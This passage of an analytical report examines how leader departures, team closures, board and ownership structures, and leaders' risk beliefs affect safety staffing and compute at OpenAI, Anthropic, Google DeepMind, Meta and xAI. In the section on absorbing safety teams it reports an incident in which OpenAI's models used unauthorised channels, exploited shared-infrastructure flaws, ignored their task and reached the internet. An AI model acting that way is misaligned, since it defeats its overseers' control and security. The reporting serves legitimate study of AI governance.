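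Achiam resigned five months after his team closed, so his resignation cannot have caused the closure. The closure may have led him to resign, since he had lost his team and received a new title, but he could equally have left for other reasons.

Observers also disagree about how much of Mission Alignment's work concerned safety. Platformer described the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Ropek, citing OpenAI's description, wrote that it worked to keep AI systems safe and aligned with human values. Gizmodo took it to be the successor to Superalignment, which had been a research team more than three times its size.

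The Information put OpenAI's workforce at roughly 4,500 in March 2026, so the seven employees made up about 0.16% of it, and a company-wide headcount would barely have shown the change if all seven had stopped doing safety work. The disruption to their projects may have mattered more. Some of Brundage's projects had moved to Achiam's team in late 2024, and OpenAI broke up that team within about 16 months. If half of a team's projects survive each move, only a quarter survive two. Neither Platformer nor Ropek reported any change in compute. The team's authority is hard to judge because its formal powers, if it had any, are not public.

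### The July 2026 merger

Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that Heidecke had told OpenAI staff he was leaving. He had joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found another AI company. Stan wrote that Heidecke's work covered model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had written to staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, in a larger role as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, would become interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

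Chen attributed the change to the pace of model development. He wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired in a statement that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Chen links the merger to the pace of releases, though PYMNTS does not quote him on competitors. His reasoning does not by itself require a merger, because a company that finds its safety work hard to coordinate at high speed could instead hire more safety staff or release models less often. His account also implies that if the demands on safety are rising, a flat budget is falling behind.

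PYMNTS and aidatumpoint both place the reorganisation before Heidecke's exit. That makes it less likely that his departure prompted the merger, and more likely that he left because of it or that both followed from the same decision. The order is not conclusive, because he may have told Chen of his plans weeks before he told the staff. Stan writes in one place that the reorganisation led to Heidecke's exit and in another that it came afterwards.

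Aidatumpoint objected to the reorganisation because Glaese reports to Chen, which means the safety teams now answer to the head of research. If a safety specialist wants to delay a model that Chen's researchers want to finish, Chen can decide. But Glaese, who now leads the safety teams, already led alignment work, and she may have more influence with Chen than Heidecke did.

Stan also noted that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years. The merger may therefore have restored an earlier arrangement.

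The safety teams had already lost some access to the top of the company. The Information reported that in March 2026 Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on supply chains, data centres and raising capital. Safety objections would therefore no longer reach the chief executive directly, even though no one had left. Altman gave fundraising as one of his reasons, so the decision is also an example of financial pressure changing who speaks for safety.

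The merger came with no reported layoffs or change in compute, but several experienced people left around the same time. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. According to Obsolete, in April 2025 she was chairing the Safety Advisory Group, the committee in which OpenAI had just consolidated its safety governance.

Gizmodo offered a generous interpretation: the places where a young industry needs safety checks keep changing, and a sensible test can become a needless bottleneck. It found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster, which was the less generous interpretation.

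### The Preparedness dispute

Heidecke was due to leave at the end of July. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the same time. OpenAI denies disbanding it, but in both accounts different senior specialists lead the work on cyber risk and the work on biological risk.

The accounts also agree that the team's leader changed. According to the correction in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change to the team is that Dylan Scandinaro no longer heads it. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which followed the Financial Times account, reported that he was staying at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI. OpenAI's denial lists self-improvement among the three areas with their own research leaders, so he may be one of those leaders.

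In its statement, OpenAI mentions nobody between these research leaders and Jain. Jain is responsible for all of safety, so she has to divide her attention between catastrophic risk and her other duties. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by saying whether the three groups share a budget and whether anyone below Jain works full time on how their risks interact.

Engadget, again citing the Financial Times, wrote that OpenAI had described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before its share sale. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had recently closed its video app, Sora. This account of the motive is somewhat uncertain because it is second-hand and comes from an article that Engadget later corrected. "Streamlining" could mean removing duplicated work rather than spending less on safety.

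Brockman gave another reason, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He said OpenAI's technical progress required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would integrate safety and security more deeply with research and model development. The two explanations are compatible, because a company preparing to sell shares may want fewer separate teams and also believe its safety specialists will do more good inside the remaining teams.

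Judging by both accounts, Preparedness was left without a single leader with authority over its whole field. No reliable report shows a fall in staff or compute, but a change of authority can matter even without one. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Somebody has to determine that a model has reached that level, and a specialist in one area has less standing to do so than the head of a team that covers every area.

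### Whether absorbing a safety team makes models safer

The best argument for absorbing safety staff into the teams that train models is timing. A biologist who works alongside the people training a model can ask them to remove dangerous material from the training data. A separate team that receives the model when it is nearly finished can only recommend filters, retraining or a delay, each of which takes more time or money than fixing the data would have. Faster releases strengthen this argument because they leave less time for late repairs.

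The main argument against breaking up a central safety team is that some dangers cross the boundaries between specialists. In the July incident, OpenAI's models used unauthorised channels to communicate, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident combined hacking skill, disregard for the assigned task and weak internal security. A cyber specialist, an alignment researcher and a security engineer might each have seen only a manageable part of it. But it happened before the reported break-up of Preparedness, so having a central team did not prevent it.

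Absorbed specialists may also become less independent. If the manager who sets a specialist's pay is also responsible for the launch date, objecting is riskier for the specialist. Suppose that specialists inside product teams notice 80% of serious flaws and press 70% of those hard enough to get them fixed. A separate team notices only 60%, because it arrives later, but presses 95% of those hard enough. The first arrangement fixes 56% of the flaws and the second 57%, so in this example the loss of independence roughly cancels the gain in detection.

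A company could also keep both embedded specialists and a separate team to review their work. If the two groups missed flaws independently, together they would fix about 81% of them. The real figure would be lower, because a flaw that is hard for one group to notice is usually hard for the other. Even so, absorbing safety specialists into the teams that build the models is easier to defend if some reviewers remain outside those teams. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might serve that purpose, depending on who now sits on it and whether it still examines all kinds of risk together.

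### Teams that outlived their leaders

OpenAI closed some teams after their leaders left, but not all. The table includes leaders who moved to other jobs inside the company, because their teams also lost an advocate.

| Date | Change of leader | What happened to the team |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Dave Willner left Trust and Safety | OpenAI replaced it with three safety groups |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike left Superalignment | OpenAI closed it |
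| July 2024 | OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry from Preparedness | It continued under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| October 2024 | Brundage left AGI Readiness | OpenAI closed it |
| Late 2024 | Weng left Safety Systems | It continued under Heidecke |
| Early 2025 | Candela left Preparedness | It continued, with Scandinaro as head from February 2026 |
| Early 2026 | Achiam moved from Mission Alignment | OpenAI closed it |
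| July 2026 | Heidecke left Safety Systems | It continued under Jain, within research |
| July 2026 | Scandinaro stopped leading Preparedness | Disputed |

Willner's case is the clearest example of a vacancy that did not lead to a cut. OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and split the work among Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). It reorganised because a leader had left, as the vacancy argument predicts, but the change broadened its safety programme. Executives can use a vacancy to change a team, and how they change it depends on what they already wanted.

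The teams that OpenAI closed worked on long-term research, policy advice and the company's mission. Safety Systems and Preparedness, which survived several changes of leader, did testing and other work that OpenAI needed for each release. A leader's departure may therefore be most dangerous to a team whose work isn't needed for a launch. This is a hypothesis to test on later departures, because it rests on only nine cases and the distinction between the teams was drawn after the outcomes were known. If the Financial Times is right about Preparedness, that team is already an exception.

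A safety team that survives a reorganisation may still lose resources. The Obsolete Newsletter wrote that after Madry's removal, OpenAI gave his safety duties to another team and in effect made them a lower priority. When Candela stepped down, his permanent successor did not arrive for about ten months, long enough to miss three quarterly compute reviews.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They reportedly left after a dispute over safety in which they tried to remove Altman, though Anthropic disputes this account. Two years later, OpenAI made the Superalignment pledge, a much bigger commitment than before, even though it had lost some of its strongest safety advocates. It largely failed to deliver the promised compute.

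Anthropic has lost safety staff too, including Scandinaro, who went to OpenAI in February 2026. No visible cut followed, but a change in his team's budget would not be discernible from Anthropic's company-wide spending. His move also shows that counting resignations at one developer can mislead, because people who leave may continue similar work at another.

Even if a safety leader's resignation from Google DeepMind or xAI were widely reported, outsiders might be unable to check whether the leader's team shrank afterwards, because the parent companies' accounts do not list safety resources separately. At any developer, the best test of whether losing a safety leader leads to cuts would be a case where the leader left suddenly for personal reasons, such as illness. An earlier cut or a change of strategy would not explain that departure, so a later fall in the team's resources would be much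 better evidence that losing an advocate had caused the fall.

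## Changes in ownership, legal form and board control

The executives who divide up a developer's chips answer to a board of directors. As Anthropic explains in its description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the board usually selects and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage everyone else. Boards approve large financings, and some can block a release, but they rarely decide how many people or chips a safety team gets.

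A company's legal form determines what its directors must consider. Anthropic and the main OpenAI business are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Voting control determines who picks the directors, and it can change while the legal form stays the same. Anthropic's S-1, for example, described a plan to issue a special share to the founders just before the listing, while the company remained a public benefit corporation. If a larger company absorbs the developer, the parent's executives control its budget.

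The public benefit form sets no minimum for safety work. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who fail to balance the competing interests, but gives members of the public no such right. In a listed company, shareholders need only about $2 million of stock between them to sue. They could sue directors for spending too much on safety as easily as for spending too little.

A board that can block releases can still affect safety spending. Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a day, and the board will delay it by four weeks if the testing looks thin. The delay would cost $1.4 billion, so extra testers who lowered the chance of a delay by five percentage points would be worth $70 million to the company, even to an executive with no interest in safety. This reason to hire them disappears if everyone expects the board to approve whatever it sees. A veto also gives the company little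 reason to fund a four-year research project on controlling future AI systems, because there is no launch to delay.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed to end that control, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls. This recapitalisation also changed how much of the business each investor owned.

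The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, regardless of the size of its stake, and it can also remove them. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most other kinds of share that could vote for directors. The foundation can give up its Class N shares only voluntarily.

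The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the company is also meant to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings as an observer. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get.

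The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes another condition, which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. That is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the two. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise a campaign against the restructuring, called this rule and the committee's power to halt deployments "silver linings".

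It is unclear whether the mission-only rule applies to how the company divides its compute. A director could reasonably treat the number of chips for safety research as a safety question, but the managers who divide the chips could call it an ordinary business decision.

Neither attorney general's published conditions include a minimum for safety staff, compute or spending. The closest thing to a budget power is a clause in the California memorandum that requires OpenAI to give the foundation, without charge, the staff, technology and support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could conceivably use this clause to run its own safety research group with OpenAI's models and employees, although nothing requires it to. A request on that scale might lead to a dispute over what the foundation reasonably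 needs.

### How much control the foundation uses

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the two boards supports his doubt. The foundation had a year from the recapitalisation to meet a requirement that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Foundation directors who object to how the company treats safety may therefore be objecting to decisions they helped make.

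Under the new structure, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This would answer Weissman if the committee had insisted on the decision over managers' objections, but managers may have reached it themselves.

The attorneys general can monitor some changes. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a serious weakening of its Class N rights. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI could break up a safety team or halve its compute without triggering any of these notices, though officials could ask about either at a quarterly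 meeting. Obsolete reported that the attorneys general reserve the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions.

These conditions could also change. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Such a request would be a visible warning before any effect on safety staff.

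### Evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case produced sworn evidence about OpenAI's safety work, but the court never ruled on whether the company had neglected it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Associated Press, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims on that ground (Fortune, 2026).

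According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products. She also said she had worried about the directors who joined after Altman's return because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. When OpenAI closed her team in late 2024, it gave members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. Her account is evidence that a developer can lose some of a team's work even when it gives every member the chance to stay.

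The Mendocino Voice also reports that Campbell learned in late 2024 that OpenAI would disband its Superalignment team, but that team had already closed in May 2024. Either Campbell or the reporter may have got the date wrong, and the error does not affect what she said about her own team.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays reports of a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered no. If she is right, a false assurance from the chief executive could have been enough to bypass the board, even with its formal powers intact and perhaps its staff too. OpenAI's present committee faces a similar danger because it depends on managers to tell it which models need its approval.

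Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a required safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. The questions he was answering assumed facts that Musk's side hoped to prove, so his testimony gives an expert's view of a board's duties but is not evidence of what Altman did.

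None of the testimony in these accounts includes a figure for safety staff or compute. The newsletter Sources reported that the court had unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and Murati. Those documents are more likely than the testimony reported in newspapers to contain a compute budget or a refused request.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

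Anthropic described a more complicated division of power in its S-1. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither class entitles its holder to any of the profits.

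Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that a majority decides. Four of the seven can therefore direct all of the founders' 50.1% of the vote, leaving public shareholders with at most 49.9%. Strategic business partners hold Class N stock, which generally has no vote, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares.

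The table compares the main holders of power at the two companies.

| Holder | Formal power | Possible effect on safety resources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Can choose directors who demand more safety work, or claim staff and technology for its own |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt releases and require safeguards | Can withhold approval until testing improves |
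| Anthropic's trust | Elects and removes most directors | Can replace directors who accept too little safety work |
| Anthropic's founders | 50.1% of general votes | Can elect the other directors, and those who are executives can influence budgets directly |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Can sell their shares or sue |

No class of Anthropic stock carries a vote on safety spending. If the trustees decided that the company was spending too little, they could not order Dario Amodei to spend more. They also could not dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. They could replace their directors with people who would press him to spend more and who could remove him as a last resort. The founders' 50.1% would not count in choosing those directors.

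The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if employees side with them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1. Employees other than the founders will hold Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters. On this reading, staff could decide a dispute between the trustees and the founders. Many employees joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, but they also own shares that could lose value if there were an expensive delay.

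In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Altman. They held valuable equity, and Microsoft and venture capitalists also applied pressure, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's trustees could likewise win a vote and then find that too few people were willing to work for the new leadership.

Before the public filing, Fortune described a rule that let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors end the trust. If such a rule still applied, required two-thirds of the votes and counted the Class F share, the other shareholders, with only 49.9% of the votes, could not end the trust without the founders. The trust would then rely on the founders for protection from investors, although it exists partly as a check independent of the founders.

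An L.A. Times columnist found it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and the board's majority tried to intervene. The question may stay important for decades, because the Class F share lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave, but he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees of that kind might insist on capable directors and honest accounts without asking what share of compute goes to safety.

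The board's safety and risk committee is a more natural place for that question. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both have experience of large organisations, which may help them read a budget, though neither is an AI researcher. Anthropic has used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations, which gives an executive a role in choosing some of the people who oversee management.

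The trust's vetoes over big advances in capability are less secure than its power to elect directors, because the vetoes come from a safety framework that Anthropic can rewrite.

### Safety teams inside larger companies

Google and Meta pay for AI research out of large profits from other businesses, so their safety teams do not depend on the next funding round. If those teams shrink, safety cuts can happen even when a developer does not need to raise money.

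In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with its own Google Brain research group to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Rohin Shah and colleagues on its AGI safety team wrote in August 2024 that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which together nearly doubled its size. These figures are self-reported and cover only one team, but they show no visible cut after a major restructuring.

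A merger can still lower a safety team's share of the workforce without any job losses. If a laboratory with 40 safety researchers among 1,000 employees joins a group with 10 among 1,000, safety falls from 4% of the laboratory's staff to 2.5% of the combined staff. Shah and colleagues gave growth rates only for their own team, so their figures cannot show whether safety kept pace with the rest of Google DeepMind.

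Meta is a better example of a team disappearing without a funding problem. The Information reported in November 2023 that the company had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. The team had worked more on problems such as bias than on catastrophic risk. Meta said the move would help it build responsible features into its products, and OpenAI later made a similar argument for placing safety specialists closer to model development.

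Meta's decision shows that absorption can happen through reorganisation inside an ordinary corporation that does not need outside funding. Meta had no separate AI company whose ownership or legal form had changed. Money may still have mattered, since Meta was cutting costs across the business in 2023 after a fall in its share price. It also wanted more people working on generative AI.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, across research, product and infrastructure teams. The cuts may have included safety staff, but the total does not show whether they lost their jobs at a higher or lower rate than other employees. Layoffs can also reduce safety work without targeting it, for example when a team loses the only two people who understood a particular test.

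Shareholders at Meta have sometimes pushed for more safety. The Straits Times reported that the company agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings. Meta could resist them because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Anthropic defends the same kind of founder control as protection from investors who might want it to be less careful, but whether such control helps safety depends on what the founder wants.

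Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired it while preparing for its own share sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk was in charge throughout, so if xAI's safety staff fell after the acquisition, the new ownership would be a weaker explanation than at a company that had also changed bosses.

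The merger may have changed the competition for chips. The L.A. Times reported that Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceX's AI subsidiary $120.5 billion for computing capacity. The subsidiary's own safety and capability researchers cannot use the chips it rents to Anthropic. The deal also shows that a parent company can sometimes earn more by renting out a laboratory's chips than by letting the laboratory use them.

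### Whether structure changed first

OpenAI's first team closures came before its recapitalisation. It closed Superalignment in May 2024 and announced the end of AGI Readiness that October, a year before the new structure took effect. It also shortened some of its testing before the recapitalisation. Anticipation of the new structure could have contributed to the second closure, since OpenAI was planning the change by then and Delaware's attorney general opened her review on 9 October. It is less likely to explain the closure of Superalignment, whose compute problems went back to 2023.

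Those early closures also weaken the claim that the recapitalisation made later ones easier. OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024, when the nonprofit still controlled the whole business, so that control did not protect them. As far as the published documents show, the old structure would not have required any extra approval for OpenAI to disband the seven-person Mission Alignment team in early 2026.

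Superalignment's compute shortage better fits the timing of a later change, the replacement of OpenAI's directors after November 2023. But the same crisis sidelined Sutskever, so it's impossible to tell from the timing alone whether the shortage worsened because of a weaker board or Sutskever's absence.

OpenAI's board strengthened some decision-making powers while managers were closing teams. On 15 September 2024, the board gave the Safety and Security Committee the powers that California later wrote into its memorandum. Managers closed the AGI Readiness team the following month. The stronger committee could have demanded better tests for the next model, but it had no obvious reason to save a team that advised on policy.

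In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, eight months before it publicly filed its plan for the Class F share. The trust already existed but did not prevent the change, whether because the trustees agreed with it or because they could not stop it. The new share structure is too recent to explain any known fall in Anthropic's safety resources. After the listing, the company's research compute can be compared with the July 2026 measurement.

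## Changes in what leaders believe about risk

Even a board with full power over a developer's budget will let safety work shrink if its members decide the work is not worth the money. Four beliefs could lead to that decision, and a leader can hold some of these beliefs and still be very worried about AI.

### Four beliefs in the allocation model

Leaders may conclude that a danger is smaller than they had thought. Anthropic did so on a small scale in October 2024. Its safety framework had required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company came to believe that abilities at the original threshold did not require those safeguards.

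Leaders may also think the danger is further off. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A distant danger justifies less spending now because researchers can study it later, with better tools and on models closer to the dangerous ones. It is also a reason to favour long-term research over tests before each release.

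A leader who is as worried about risk as ever may doubt that more safety work would achieve much. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman seemed somewhat doubtful about theoretical research in May 2024, when they responded to Jan Leike's complaints by emphasizing tests of current models. Such doubt shrinks the total safety budget only if the leader sees no better safety project to fund. Otherwise, it can move money from one kind of safety work to another.

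Leaders may believe that their company does more good by staying at the frontier than by holding back, which would make capability work a way of pursuing safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls his version of this view the "race to the top". In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced in October 2026, Amodei argued that a company has far more power to raise the industry's standards if its models are among the best.

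In the allocation model, safety's share of compute is b/(a+b), where a and b are the weights that decision-makers put on capability and safety. The first three beliefs lower b, and the belief in staying at the frontier raises a. The table uses invented numbers.

| Change of belief | a | b | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 94 | 6 | 6.0% |
| The danger is half as large | 94 | 3 | 3.1% |
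| The danger is five years further off, and leaders discount later harm by 10% a year | 94 | 3.7 | 3.8% |
| Safety compute prevents half as much harm | 94 | 3 | 3.1% |
| A lead over rivals makes capability more valuable | 114 | 6 | 5.0% |

The more firmly leaders hold the frontier belief, the less their growing concern about risk will raise safety's share. Normally, leaders who become twice as concerned would double b to 12, and safety's share would rise to 11.3%. But if they value capability only for the influence over safety that it gives them, doubling their concern also doubles a, to 188, and the share stays at 6%. No real company fits this extreme case, since all of them also want revenue.

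### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. In it, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

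Anthropic's commitment always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund concluded that the commitment had been conditional in principle, but that Anthropic had given the impression that it was binding and had failed to correct that impression.

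Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises at least to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the industry.

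Anthropic would still delay highly capable models in two situations, which the policy describes in an appendix. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon develop such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The appendix therefore doesn't cover a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation that worried people most in 2023.

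### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. It often could not tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly and now put growth and competitiveness first. And one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. Jared Kaplan was blunter, telling *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Futurism).

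Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws. He wrote that neither higher risk from current models nor a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted the change. In his view, work towards ASL-3 had gone well because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The next levels seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either gamble on projects that would probably waste resources or make small improvements and hope the deadline stayed far away.

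Karnofsky's account combines two of the four beliefs. He doubted that rushing to reach the higher levels would improve safety much, and he thought a unilateral pause would help less responsible competitors. He did not argue that the danger was remote. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and the old commitment was hard to keep because those thresholds were so near. A developer can therefore weaken a safety promise because it expects danger sooner, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the second belief.

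Critics accepted parts of this reasoning. Mowshowitz approved of Anthropic admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them would make future trust and coordination harder between developers and with governments. Williams and Freund had already thought a real pause unlikely, and came to prefer that Anthropic admit this rather than keep a commitment it would not follow. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without also adopting the new reports. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

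### A changed commitment and a changed budget

Version 3.0 did not cut any team or chip allocation. Williams and Freund stressed that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones.

The policy had influenced budgets, though. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic advised other developers to delay training and product launches when they missed safety deadlines. It said that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had needed to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. A team has a strong case for funding if it can say that the company can't train its next model without the new hires. Under version 3.0, the team has to argue instead that the company will miss a public goal.

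Karnofsky expected the weaker argument to work nearly as well, or better. In his experience, the old policy had motivated people mainly because everyone at the company knew that its leaders publicly supported a goal and that falling short would be embarrassing. He conceded that the question was open. One early result favours his view. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October 2026 the company finished a project to build an automated system that searches for ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged that the system met the goal of at least matching the outside hackers in its reward programme. This is Anthropic's own report about one goal, and the company had chosen its goals partly because they were achievable.

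Neither the old policy nor the new one guaranteed safety teams a fixed budget. The first version included a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's most dangerous capabilities during testing. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort of likely attackers. The same revision lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Version 3.0 makes a senior official responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy without specifying an amount. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals.

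Anthropic had no published safety share before July 2026, so outsiders cannot compare its safety budget before and after the rewrite. Its behaviour around that time does not fit a simple retreat from safety. It dropped its promise to delay dangerous models in February 2026, and Amodei wrote that it first had models of its Mythos class that same month. He wrote that Anthropic held them back from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. A sceptic could reply that having a powerful new model gives a company a reason to drop such a promise.

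### What four leaders said and what their companies did

Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team five weeks later and then failed to give it anything close to the promised compute. In May 2025, a month after testers described OpenAI's shortened safety tests, Altman told US senators that requiring government approval before AI releases would be "disastrous". His objection was about regulation and competition with China, and he could have held that view without thinking AI had become any safer.

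Altman's stated concern rose again in September 2026, when he and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for developers to slow down (Exame, *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA*, 2026). By then OpenAI had put its safety teams under its head of research and, according to a disputed Financial Times account, disbanded Preparedness. Anyone predicting safety resources from Altman's public worry would have expected generous support for Superalignment in late 2023 and no merger in 2026.

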